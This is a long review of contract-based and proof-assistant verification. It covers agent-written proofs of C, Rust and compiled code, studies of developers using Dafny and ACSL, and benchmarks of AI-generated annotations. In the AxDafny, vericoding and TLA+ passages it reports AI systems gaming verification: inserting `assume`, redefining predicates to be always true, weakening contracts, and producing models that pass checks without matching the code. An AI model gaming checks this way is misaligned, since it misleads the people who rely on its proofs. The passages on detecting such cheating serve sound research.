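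The total comes to about 14 seconds of human time per line, compared with half a day for seL4. This comparison overstates the improvement, since the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel should do, while most of the Accord proofs cover only memory safety and the absence of other run-time errors. The agents also proved functional correctness for a search tree and the signature scheme ML-DSA, though the ML-DSA proof relies on several assumptions and doesn't cover termination. The 14 seconds also exclude the work of building Accord.

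The machines did far more work than the people, running for up to 2,695 hours and, in the cases with complete records, using about 41 million tokens per line of C. Checking can also be slow. For one function in the hashing code, every proof step succeeded, but Rocq's final check of the whole proof exceeded the time limit.

Accord also helped to find an out-of-bounds read in an implementation of SLH-DSA, another signature scheme. The library stores an expected buffer length, which is zero until the caller chooses an algorithm. The bug appears when a program makes these calls:

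1. It supplies a buffer of length 0. This matches the expected length, so the library accepts it.
2. It chooses the algorithm, which changes the expected length to 16.
3. It asks the library to use the buffer. The library copies 16 bytes from a buffer that has none.

Accord had written a precondition for the first function requiring the caller to have already chosen the algorithm, though the function's own proof didn't need it. A human reviewer read the contract, considered why the precondition was there, and found a call order that the library accepted but couldn't handle safely. The library's developers fixed the bug in August 2026. Rocq would have accepted a proof with that precondition, because the precondition excludes the dangerous calls.

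### Proofs about compiled programs

Two projects from autumn 2026 prove properties of machine code, the instructions a processor executes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) applies Google DeepMind's agents to `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol. A person guides one agent as it writes specifications in Lean, then approves them. Other agents write the proofs, which count only if Lean's kernel checks them against the approved specifications, so an agent can't succeed by weakening the theorem.

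The properties include *forward secrecy*, which means someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and *post-compromise security*, which means a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The work covers unmodified `libsignal` code, but only the parts that one test program uses. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that this program handles only one-to-one sessions and messages.

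Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers more software but proves less about each program. With the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. As Li and colleagues explain, the team started from 239 existing fuzz tests and proved in Rocq that each test ends normally on every input below 64 megabytes. Fuzzing tries only a sample of those inputs. The proofs don't cover other ways of calling the library or show that its results are correct.

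Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published zlib format, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Unlike the Lean conversion, this proof is about C code already in use. OpenNET reports that the whole project contains about 180 million lines of Rocq and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs while working on it. The proofs are for RISC-V processors, so programs compiled for other processors would need new proofs.

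### Trusted bases compared

De Moura's other main objection to solvers is that people have to trust them. A bug in an SMT solver can make the verifier accept a contract that the code violates. If a Lean command or an AI model makes a similar mistake, it produces a flawed proof and the kernel rejects it. The kernel is only a few thousand lines long, and people have written independent versions of it in Rust and Lean, so a disagreement between them can reveal a bug. A Frama-C user can also try several solvers on one formula, but they all get that formula from WP, so comparing their results doesn't check whether WP generated it correctly.

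The kernel is only one part of the trusted base:

| Method | What checks the proof | What connects the code to the proof | What turns the code into a running program |
|---|---|---|---|
| WP, for C | WP and an SMT solver | WP's model of C | A C compiler |
| Accord, for C | Rocq's kernel | A model of C and a translator | A C compiler |
| Aeneas, for Rust | Lean's kernel and two compiled procedures | Two translators and some hand-written axioms | The Rust compiler |
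| zlib in Lean | Lean's kernel | Nothing further, since the code is already in Lean | Lean's compiler and runtime, and a C compiler |
| AlphaProof Code | Lean's kernel | A model of the processor's instructions | Nothing further, since the proof is about compiled code |

All five also depend on the specification and the hardware.

Proof assistants have a clear advantage in that they can check the rules used to reason about code. WP's rules for assignments, loops and calls are built into the tool, and a mistake in them can make a false contract provable, as happened with `goto` loops. Accord uses a set of rules called VST, and Rocq has checked a proof that they agree with the model of C. VST has no rule for `goto`, so Accord's agents rewrite code that uses it, and a person reviews the change.

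The model of C itself still needs trust. Accord's model, Clight, is more permissive than the C standard in some ways. Consider this code:

```c
int *p;
{ int x = 7; p = &x; }
return *p;
```

In standard C, `x` no longer exists after the closing brace, so reading `*p` is undefined behaviour. In Clight, `x` lasts until the function returns, so the read is defined. Clight also ignores the C rule that limits which types of pointer may access the same memory, so Accord's guarantee assumes that the compiler doesn't use that rule to optimise. A small kernel can't detect either difference.

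Using CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq, reduces how much of the compiler must be trusted. An earlier study that tested compilers with random programs found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisations, but some in its unverified front end. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes converting CompCert to Lean in six weeks with coding agents working in parallel.

Users of proof assistants sometimes accept a larger trusted base for speed. Ho and colleagues rely on two Lean commands that run compiled code instead of having the kernel check every step. They also trust axioms for parts of Rust's standard library and for special processor instructions. Their proofs don't cover timing leaks, where a program's running time reveals something about a secret key. De Moura uses such a leak as an example of what a proof would catch, but SymCrypt's developers look for leaks by testing the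 compiled program.

Specifications can also be long. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) compares the method to Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof fills hundreds of pages but whose statement is short enough for a person to check. For Signal, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which is 1/250 the length of the proof but longer than many programs.

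### Code outside Lean

Most software isn't written in Lean, and de Moura proposes rebuilding the important parts in it in the long term, starting with cryptography, core libraries and storage. He says Lean's speed is close to that of Haskell and OCaml. Writing in Lean suits new algorithms well. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes a program that infers a simple machine's rules from its behaviour. The program and its proofs are both in Lean, so the proofs apply to the code that runs rather than to a separate model of it.

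For existing code in another language, someone has to write a model of it in the proof assistant, and the model may not match the code. A Lean version of `list_length` would naturally count with numbers that have no upper limit. Its proof would succeed without any restriction on the length, although the C function can overflow. Aeneas avoids this mistake because it keeps Rust's fixed-size numbers and treats overflow as a failure. But it doesn't support raw pointers or concurrency, and Ho and colleagues have to model functions that use such features by hand.

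The risk is greater when an AI writes the model freely. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that a language model may leave out an error path, and that no proof about the model will reveal this. In a test they cite, Claude modelled Etcd, a widely used distributed database, in the specification language TLA+. Its model was essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses, and it passed every check despite having little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, recommend mechanical translation, because fixing one faulty rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it. It takes less work to run the model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results,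 though this can miss differences.

Function contracts are also still needed in a proof assistant. Accord writes one for every function it verifies. The Lean theorem about `reduce` has a precondition and a postcondition, and proofs about callers can use the theorem in place of the function's body, as WP uses a contract.

AI changes which contracts people have to read. In the SymCrypt project, agents write the loop invariants and the contracts of internal functions. People can ignore these, because Lean checks that the final theorem follows. They still review the contracts of the public functions and the formal version of the cryptographic standard. Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one component early in the project. An agent now formalises, implements and verifies an additional algorithm in about a week, and human review then takes a few days. But agents and people can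 divide the work the same way with WP or Dafny, since a person who trusts the verifier doesn't need to read a proved invariant there either.

### Solvers in Lean, interactive proof in Dafny

Contract verifiers and proof assistants are becoming more alike. Lean now has `grind`, a command that searches for proofs much as an SMT solver does. Ho and colleagues added 29,000 lines of Lean for reasoning about translated Rust, so a person or an AI can often prove routine arithmetic with one command, as with `reduce`.

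Developers of automatic verifiers are adding interactive proof. The programme of *Dafny 2026 @ POPL*, a research workshop in January 2026, included a talk on an interactive proof mode for Dafny by a team that included Dafny's creator, Rustan Leino. Another talk described an automatic verifier built in Lean.

Some projects already combine the two. Li and colleagues describe AutoRocq, in which an AI agent takes proof obligations that WP generates from annotated C and proves them in Rocq. A team can keep its ACSL contracts and no longer has to trust the solver for those obligations, though it still has to trust WP's translation. Anthropic's experiments also used both kinds of tool, since besides the Rocq proofs they included an interpreter for part of Python, which Claude wrote in Rust with the solver-based verifier Verus.

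## Can programmers write, read and maintain contracts?

Every approach described so far still requires people to write or review some contracts. Code repositories show what developers write when contracts are available, mostly for run-time checks. Interviews and surveys show where people struggle when they try to prove contracts.

### What developers write

*Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* (Schiller, Donohue and colleagues, 2014) analysed 90 open-source C# projects that used Microsoft's Code Contracts framework. The projects had 43,823 contract clauses in 3.5 million lines of code, or about one clause for every 80 lines. Preconditions accounted for 68% of the clauses, postconditions for 26% and class invariants for 6%. Of all clauses, 73% checked only that data was present, for example that a reference wasn't null or a string wasn't empty. Of the postconditions, 18% just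 repeated the code, for example by stating that a method returns the field that its code returns.

*Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java over more than 7,700 revisions. The latest versions total 830,747 lines, while the paper's figure of 260 million counts every revision separately. In two thirds of the projects, at least a third of the functions had a precondition or postcondition. Null checks were again the most common content, appearing in 80% to 96% of preconditions in the C# projects. "For all" and "there exists" almost never appeared in preconditions or postconditions. The contract for `max_of` is unusual in this respect, since both its `ensures` clauses need one.

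The two studies seem to disagree about preconditions. Estler and colleagues found no consistent preference, since preconditions were more common in ten projects, postconditions in nine, and two showed no difference. The studies differ partly because Estler and colleagues counted functions with each kind of contract, while Schiller and colleagues counted clauses, and preconditions tend to have more clauses. Language also matters, since all six projects that clearly favoured preconditions were in C# or Java, while three of the four that clearly favoured postconditions were in Eiffel.

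Some Eiffel programmers also wrote more demanding postconditions, with up to 39% of the postconditions in some projects using `old`, as the one for `withdraw` does. The figure was at most 3% in Java and almost zero in C#. Meyer (2014), who co-wrote the study, concludes in a blog post about it, *New article*, that programmers use contracts "as a matter of course" when the language supports them.

The sample can't support such a general claim. It excluded projects with contracts on fewer than 5% of their elements, and of 44 Java projects that officially used JML, only six had enough contracts and revisions to qualify. Several of the 21 projects are verification tools, including Dafny. Estler and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the developers were supporters of formal specification.

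The study's most encouraging result is that developers changed a function's body much more often than its contract, so callers could rely on a fairly stable description. But a check that an argument isn't null remains valid after almost any rewrite of the body, so the contracts may be stable partly because they specify so little. Counting changes also can't show whether a contract is right or whether anyone reads it.

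To find out what contracts developers could have written, Schiller and colleagues ran four of the 90 projects with Daikon, a tool that reports properties that held on every observed run. Excluding frame conditions, 34% to 57% of the reported properties were specific to the application, such as which methods increase a counter. The average was 22% for the contracts that developers had written across all 90 projects. Some of the properties Daikon suggested held only because of how the program was tested. For example, the researchers tested a news reader with only one username, so Daikon could report the username as a constant.

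They then gave two developers a tool that inserts suggested contracts into the code. Both added more detailed contracts, but only in the kinds of places where they already used contracts. One had never written a class invariant and rejected every one the tool suggested. Two people are too few to generalise from, but contracts don't seem to stay simple only because they take effort to write.

Another reason may be what a team uses contracts for. Only one of the four projects ran Microsoft's static contract checker, and that project's developer wrote frame conditions because the checker required them. A developer on another project didn't know the checker existed, and a third team found it slow and prone to false alarms.

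### Three studies of people who prove contracts

For *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (2025), Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 14 Dafny users for about an hour each. All had worked on a Dafny project of more than 500 lines, and half on one of at least 10,000. The researchers found them through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and referrals.

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 practitioners from 17 institutions and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twenty-six of the practitioners used automatic verifiers, 15 used proof assistants, and some used both. Only three described themselves as software developers or proof engineers. The others were researchers and students, and 17 of the 30 had helped to develop a tool they used. However, 27 of the interviews covered projects in industry.

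For the third study, *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025) collected 1,420 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, including 530 about Dafny and 474 about Frama-C. They used software to group the questions by vocabulary, then labelled 145 of them by hand. They also surveyed 31 users, 18 of whom had at most three years' experience.

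Brugger and colleagues give the most detailed counts:

| Difficulty | Interviewees who raised it (of 29) |
|---|---|
| **Specifying** | |
| Expressing requirements formally | 7 |
| Making a specification strong enough but still provable | 5 |
| Stating it clearly and accurately | 4 |
| Writing so many specifications | 4 |
| **Proving** | |
| Carrying out the proof | 12 |
| Quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") | 8 |
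| Induction and recursion | 5 |
| Loop invariants | 2 |
| **Working with the tools and proofs over time** | |
| Slow verification | 16 |
| Keeping proofs up to date | 12 |
| Proofs that break after small changes | 8 |

The interviewers asked open questions, so someone who didn't mention a difficulty may still have had it.

### Deciding what to specify

Participants in the study by Mugnier and colleagues pieced specifications together from documentation, tests and existing code. Documentation is often vague, and a test covers only one input. Reading code to work out what it should do is slow, and a specification that follows the code too closely can repeat its bugs.

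Two participants who worked on cryptography first wrote each requirement in English, using fixed terms such as MUST and MAY. A tool called Duvet copied the requirements into the code as comments, and the developers translated each one into a Dafny contract. They found this very effective, but it gave them more text to maintain.

No method helps much if nobody has decided what the program should do. Eleven of the practitioners in the study by Brugger and colleagues considered verification feasible only with well-defined requirements, or of limited use without them. One said the bottleneck was getting the user's intention out of their head and into a precise form.

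An example from Mugnier and colleagues, slightly shortened here, shows how specifying and proving can go wrong separately:

```dafny
method applyDiscount(x: real, percent: real) returns (res: real)
    requires 0.0 <= x
    requires 0.0 <= percent <= 100.0
    ensures  0.0 <= res
{
    var factor := percent / 100.0;
    res := x * factor;
}
```

For a price of 50 and a percentage of 20, the method returns 10. The specification is weak, since a body that always returned zero would also satisfy it. A clue to this weakness is that the method can be proved correct without the upper limit of 100. If that limit matters to the author, the postcondition should probably include something that depends on it, such as `res <= x`. The participant who supplied the example advised reviewers to first make the postcondition as tight as possible, then make the precondition as permissive as possible.

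### Getting a proof accepted

The code satisfies this weak contract, but Dafny couldn't prove `0.0 <= res`. An inexperienced user guessed that Dafny was missing the range of `factor` and added an assertion that it lies between 0 and 1. This didn't help, because the proof involved a product of two variables, which solvers can't always handle. Here the solver didn't apply the rule that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. The proof succeeded once the user added that rule as an assertion.

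Everyone in the study debugged proofs by adding assertions or loop invariants, much as a programmer adds print statements to find an ordinary bug. One participant recalled a point in a program that needed 50 assertions. Dafny can also show counterexamples, but only one participant reported using them, with mixed results. Counterexamples sometimes appeared because the verifier lacked a fact, not because the program was wrong, and it took experience to tell which.

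In the survey by Oliveira and colleagues, 20 of the 31 participants had trouble designing a proof strategy that the verifier would accept, and 15 had trouble completing one. When asked about other difficulties, participants most often named slow tools and poor error messages, with seven mentions each. Five mentioned specifications and annotations.

Loop invariants caused less trouble than their reputation suggests. Most survey participants could identify and express them, and only two of the practitioners Brugger and colleagues interviewed raised them as a challenge. This may be a selection effect, since people who never learned to write invariants are unlikely to keep using a verifier. However, five of the labelled Stack Overflow questions asked about invariants.

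Some of the forum questions came from gaps or surprises in a particular tool. One Frama-C user tried a feature that the ACSL manual defines but WP doesn't support. Another left out the `loop assigns` clauses that WP needed. Several Dafny users misunderstood `modifies`. Most survey participants reported no such difficulty with these clauses.

### Why an unrelated edit can break a proof

A proof can start failing even though neither the function nor its contract has changed. Researchers call such a proof *unstable* or *brittle*. Dafny users told Mugnier and colleagues that a small edit elsewhere, a new version of Dafny or Z3, or even a different computer could make a proof fail. When this happens, the solver has failed to find a proof that still exists. The tool hasn't accepted a false contract, but a person has to work out why the proof failed.

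The cause is often a fact that begins with "for all". Suppose a solver is given the fact that a sorted array satisfies a[k] ≤ a[k+1] for every position k. It can't try every k, so it uses the fact only when a matching term such as a[0] appears in the formula. It then adds a[0] ≤ a[1], which contains the new term a[1]. That leads to a[1] ≤ a[2], and this can continue forever. Solvers therefore record how many such steps led to each term, and postpone or ignore terms that took too many steps.

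Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, found that this record can depend on the order in which the solver works. As a simplified example, suppose a solver can reach the same term in two steps or in five. If it takes the longer route first, it may record a depth of five, and the next fact it needs may be too deep to use. An edit that changes only the order can therefore make the proof succeed or fail.

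The surrounding program also matters because a verifier gives the solver many definitions and lemmas along with the function's own formula, so adding a definition can give the solver more facts to try before time runs out. Participants in the study by Mugnier and colleagues blamed brittle proofs on large sets of facts, quantifiers and frame conditions, and some found that the problem got worse as they proved higher-level properties. One doubted that the method would still work if the project doubled in size. Three of the 14 had never had a brittle proof, probably because their proofs were simple. Size may also explain why only one person in the survey by Oliveira and colleagues named proof stability as an additional difficulty.

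### How teams harden their proofs

Some teams set a low limit on the number of steps the solver may take, so that a proof close to failing is rejected early. Nobody in the study had a reliable way to choose the limit, and two participants had to keep raising it. Others add assertions that lead the solver to the fact it needs. Eight of the 14 controlled which facts were available to the solver, for example by hiding the body of a function or splitting a long proof into small lemmas. One participant spent a month on major restructuring to deal with brittle proofs.

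These measures reduce the automation that makes verifiers attractive. One experienced user wanted Dafny to help as little as possible, so that people would have to write out proofs that were easy to check. Splitting a method into smaller ones also creates work, because each new method needs its own contract.

Tool developers are trying to reduce this work. Verus, for example, lets programmers choose which general lemmas the solver may apply automatically. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) describes this feature and notes that Verus programs tend to be more stable than those of comparable tools.

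Researchers can measure instability by making many versions of a formula that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as variable names, and testing how often the solver succeeds. The best-known benchmark for this, Mariposa, uses proofs produced by tools such as Dafny. Cebeci and colleagues corrected the depth record in Z3 and tested the new version on the Mariposa formulas already known to be unstable. The correction reduced switches between "proved" and "unknown" by 94% without slowing the solver.

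A success rate doesn't show how much the running time varies. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (2026) describes a measure that does. It scores each version by its running time, or by twice the time limit if the solver fails, and then takes the median distance of the scores from their median. For example, if the limit is 10 seconds and three versions take 1, 2 and 3 seconds while two fail, the scores are 1, 2, 3, 20 and 20. Their median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 17 and 17, so the measure is 2 seconds.

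This number can be misleading on its own. If the version that took 3 seconds also fails, the scores become 1, 2, 20, 20 and 20, and the measure drops to zero, the same as for a perfectly stable proof. A team would also need the success rate.

### Changing verified code

Interviewees disagreed about whether verification makes code easier or harder to change. Twelve of the practitioners interviewed by Brugger and colleagues raised proof maintenance as a problem, and the researchers report a general preference for verifying code that rarely changes. But several Dafny users told Mugnier and colleagues that proofs let them optimise code they would otherwise have been afraid to change.

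The difference probably depends on what changes. An optimisation doesn't change the contract, whereas new requirements may mean revising the contract, the function's proof and its callers' proofs. But an optimisation can still take a lot of work if the old invariants no longer fit or an unrelated proof becomes unstable.

Contracts for unverified code need separate attention. A Dafny program may call a Java library whose contract the verifier assumes is correct. One participant described a case in which someone had changed such a library's code without updating its contract. The verifier couldn't detect the mismatch because it didn't check the Java code.

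### Reading contracts

In code reviews, Dafny users focused on contracts and generally skipped the proofs, since the verifier had checked them. Reviews were still long because a single change could affect the specification, the implementation and the Java or Go code that Dafny generated from it. Participants with a formal-methods background looked mainly at the specifications, while software engineers looked mainly at the code that would run. One engineer wanted a view that hid all the annotations. A practitioner in the study by Brugger and colleagues found specifications harder to understand than code.

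Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, asked people to rate ACSL annotations. SpecSyn is a system in which a language model drafts contracts and loop invariants for C functions, and WP rejects those it can't prove. The system then makes small changes to the program's behaviour and checks whether the annotations still pass. For example, the contract for `max_of` would be too weak if it still passed after the function is changed to return `a[0]`. The model adds clauses until WP rejects at least 75% of the altered programs, for up to five rounds.

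The raters were 17 master's and doctoral students who had learned ACSL and Frama-C in their courses. They read 14 functions, each with five sets of annotations, without knowing who or what had written them. They rated from 1 to 5 how much each set helped them understand the program and how well it captured what the function was meant to do:

| Source of annotations | Helps understanding | Captures intended function |
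|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| People | 3.99 | 3.95 |

AutoSpec, Preguss and SpecGen are earlier systems that also use language models. The differences among SpecGen, SpecSyn and the human-written annotations were not statistically significant. The results suggest that trained readers can find ACSL helpful, but the students only gave their impressions and didn't have to predict a function's result or find a mistake.

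Another result from Ma and colleagues suggests that readers may overlook missing clauses. Across all 50 programs in their benchmark, SpecSyn's annotations covered 76% of the human-written ones and SpecGen's covered 60%, both using GPT-5. Yet the students rated both about as highly as the complete human-written set. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers chose the 14 functions from those that every system had annotated.

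Judging whether a contract is correct is a more direct test. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports such an experiment with postconditions. For a function called `common`, 92% of participants recognised a correct postcondition, but only 10% recognised an incorrect one. For `match_parens`, 82% recognised the incorrect postcondition, but only 18% recognised the correct one. The researchers picked these functions for a follow-up study because they covered a range of difficulty, so the figures aren't averages.

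In the follow-up, ten people thought aloud while judging five functions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the English description first and then used the code to confirm their understanding. This is a sensible way to learn what a function does, but it may also make people see what they expect, which may be why Wang approved the faulty bank-balance precondition.

### Learning cost and proof assistants

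Of the 29 practitioners in the study by Brugger and colleagues, 19 saw the expertise needed for verification as a barrier to adoption. Twelve described the learning curve as steep, for automatic verifiers and proof assistants alike. Nine said that verification requires a different way of thinking from ordinary software engineering. In the Dafny study, people with a formal-methods background praised the tool's simplicity, and one had learned it on the job. Software engineers found it hard to learn and sometimes doubted it was worth the effort.

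Oliveira and colleagues compared beginners with experienced users on seven difficulties with proofs. The only statistically significant difference was that beginners had more trouble writing the clause that proves termination. Experience may matter more than this suggests, because a survey of 31 people can reliably detect only large differences. None of the three studies measured how long it takes to learn a verifier.

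Few studies of proof-assistant users exist for comparison. Mugnier and colleagues cite one from 1998, in which Aitken and colleagues observed seven users of the HOL system and found that experts worked more efficiently than novices. In 2025 Shi and colleagues studied people using Rocq and Lean on their own projects, and emphasised the value of interacting with the tool. Two professors in the Dafny study similarly said that Dafny users have to remember facts that a proof assistant would display. A comparison of Dafny with Idris, a language with dependent types, found that Dafny's proofs were shorter but gave less insight into why they were correct.

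In the interviews by Brugger and colleagues, users of each kind of tool wanted something the other offers. Users of proof assistants complained of too much manual work, while users of automatic verifiers wanted more control and more information about what the solver was doing. This supports de Moura's argument that a visible proof state is useful, at least for people. These studies don't show which kind of tool an ordinary programmer would learn faster, because none of them gave comparable groups of newcomers the same task in both.

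Nearly all the participants in studies of proved contracts were experts or had relevant training. Even the beginners in the survey by Oliveira and colleagues had all studied computing, and the researchers first sent the survey to students on a formal methods course. The evidence about ordinary programmers is therefore limited to repositories full of null checks, two developers who tried out suggested contracts, and short sessions with refinement types. Researchers also recruited mostly people who were still using verifiers, so there is even less evidence about people who gave up on them.

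## Can AI models write the annotations?

If AI models can write annotations reliably, it matters less that people find them difficult to write. Published success rates range from below 20% to 98%, and much of this spread comes from differences in the tasks researchers gave the models.

### Hints, code or contracts

For `max_of`, a researcher could set an AI model any of these tasks:

| Task | The model receives | The model writes |
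|---|---|---|
| Proof hints | The contract and the code | Loop invariants and other annotations inside the function |
| Code and proof | The contract | The code and the annotations inside it |
| Contract | The code, sometimes with comments or tests | The contract and the annotations needed to prove it |

If the model is given the contract and doesn't alter it, a successful proof means that the code does what the contract's author specified. A model that writes the contract also decides how much there is to prove. For `max_of`, it could write the two `requires` clauses and leave out both `ensures` clauses, and WP would have very little left to prove. A high success rate when models write the contracts is therefore weaker evidence that the code does what was intended, because it doesn't show that the contracts are the right ones.

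### Draft, verify, repair

Most of the successful systems run a similar loop. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe a fairly complete version for Dafny:

1. A model writes a complete file, including the missing code or annotations.
2. A script checks that every clause of the original contract is still there. It also searches for constructs that make Dafny accept a claim without proof, such as `assume`.
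3. Dafny tries to prove the file. If it fails, it reports which obligations it couldn't prove and where they are, sometimes with a counterexample.
4. A second model looks for cheating that a text search would miss, such as redefining a predicate in the contract so that it is always true.
5. If any check fails, the first model tries again. Its prompt now includes the last attempt, the errors and a running summary of lessons from earlier attempts.

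AxDafny stops after 20 attempts.

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) measured how much repair helps. They took 110 small Dafny programs, removed the contracts and all other annotations, and kept the code, a comment describing its purpose and some tests. When Dafny proves a test, it uses only the contract of the code being called, as it does for any call, so the tests exclude many contracts that are too weak.

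Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, solved 47% of the programs at the first attempt and 98.2% within eight attempts. The researchers also compared five attempts with repair against five fresh attempts, in which the model never saw Dafny's errors:

| Model | Five fresh attempts | Five attempts with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 51.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort (December 2025) | 43.6% | 75.5% |
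| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 29.1% | 30.9% |

GPT-4 gained almost nothing from repair, while the newer models gained 30 points or more. Some of that gain may come from the repair prompt, which also listed common fixes. Still, much of the progress since 2023 seems to come from better use of a verifier's errors, more than from better first drafts.

Repeated repairs leave unnecessary lines in the code, and the finished programs were 63% longer than the experts' versions. A procedure that deleted every unnecessary line reduced the excess to 11%. Faria and colleagues also tested their tool with seven master's students who had six weeks' experience with Dafny. With the tool, the students completed 86% of their tasks, compared with 42% without it, and took about half as long.

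### Proof hints on DafnyBench

The longest record of progress comes from DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs from which researchers removed the loop invariants and assertions. The model has to put back enough of them for the proof to succeed. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68% of the programs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues reran the test with the same prompts for *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89%. For over 96% of the programs, at least one of the nine models they tried succeeded.

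AxDafny raised the figure for a single model to 92.7% in 2026, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same model solved 68.5% in one attempt without repair, about what the best model of 2024 achieved with repeated attempts. Breen and colleagues report a 6.5-point lead over the best earlier result, but they compare AxDafny with a system that scored 86.2%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 89.2%, which reduces the lead to 3.5 points.

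AxDafny solves all but 57 of the programs in DafnyBench, so the benchmark has little room left to measure improvement. Many of the programs also come from public GitHub repositories that include the proofs, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training.

### Code and proof together

Bursuc and colleagues use the word "vericoding" for writing code and its proof from a given contract. Their benchmark covers Dafny, Verus and Lean, and most tasks have solutions under 100 lines. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the verifier's errors after each failure.

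| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

No single model achieved the rates in the bottom row, though people often quote them. All nine models date from 2025, so both rows are now out of date. Adding an English description of the task made no significant difference in the part of the benchmark where the researchers tried it.

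More recently, Breen and colleagues tested AxDafny on harder problems, 250 from programming competitions that they translated into Dafny contracts. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% of them in one attempt, while AxDafny solved 56.4%, including 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones. Repair continued to help after the first five attempts, whereas on DafnyBench most of its benefit came within those five.

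The researchers then compiled the proved solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the competition's own tests. Of 127 programs, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory, but none failed because of a wrong answer. The contracts specified results but not speed, so the agent could choose slow algorithms that were easy to prove correct. Dafny's translation into Python slowed the programs further.

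### Contracts for existing C code

Most C code has no contracts, so the most useful task is to write them for existing code. Models have had little ACSL to learn from. For *CASP* (2025), Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues searched 25.7 million public C files and found ACSL in 2,958. Only 1,180 of those needed nothing beyond the standard C libraries, and Frama-C could prove 292 of them unchanged. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, repaired 177 of the other 888 in up to seven rounds.

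Hertzberg and colleagues extracted CASP, a dataset of 506 C functions with proved ACSL contracts, from the files that passed. Most of the functions are short, and none depends on another function in its file. CASP is probably easier than C code in general, because it includes only functions that already have a contract Frama-C can prove.

Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, took 355 CASP files without their annotations and had three models write new ones in a single attempt. They compared the models with two tools that don't use AI. One was a script with fixed rules. If a function returns E₁ when a condition C holds and E₂ otherwise, for example, the script writes `ensures C ==> \result == E1` and a matching clause for E₂. The other was Frama-C's RTE component, which generates checks for run-time errors. With Alt-Ergo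 as the solver, WP proved these average shares of each file's obligations:

| Source of annotations | Obligations proved |
|---|---|
| RTE | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% |
| Script | 72% |

Beg and colleagues conclude that the script and RTE are more reliable than the models. But in their figures, one of these two tools did better than all three models and the other did worse. It isn't clear which did better, because the summary table gives the script 72% and RTE 99%, as above, while the detailed tables attribute each set of runs to the other tool.

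The averages are also hard to compare because they cover different sets of files, from 115 to 207 of the 355, depending on who or what wrote the annotations. The proof obligations differ too, since RTE's concern only run-time errors, while the models could also specify a function's results. Some of the models' clauses were trivially true, so they were easy to prove but useless.

*AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) adds program analysis and prover feedback, which the single attempt lacked. It analyses the program before prompting the model. In one example, a function adds up an array in a loop and returns `sum / size`. Tracing the inputs through the arithmetic shows that the sum might overflow and that `size` might be zero. AutoACSL then prompts the model for preconditions that exclude both errors, loop invariants based on the loop's bounds and updates, and a postcondition covering each path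 through the function. If WP can't prove the result, AutoACSL includes WP's errors in the next prompt.

Zhou and colleagues tested AutoACSL with Gemini 3 on 604 programs, 413 of them from CASP, and reported full proofs for 96%. They describe that figure in one place as a share of all the programs and in another as a share of those with usable contracts, so the number proved is either about 580 or about 568. When the prompt contained only the code, the rate was roughly 77%, judging by the relative improvement they report.

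Both studies tested GPT-5.2. WP proved 81% of obligations in the study by Beg and colleagues and over 88% of programs in AutoACSL. The gap is wider than these figures suggest, because a program with 15 of its 16 obligations proved scores 94% in the first study but counts as a failure in AutoACSL.

The available ACSL results, including those from older models, are:

| System | Model | Method | Result |
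|---|---|---|---|
| Hertzberg and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash (early 2025) | Up to seven repairs of faulty files | 20% of 888 files proved |
| AutoSpec | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Program analysis and repair | 65% of 57 programs proved |
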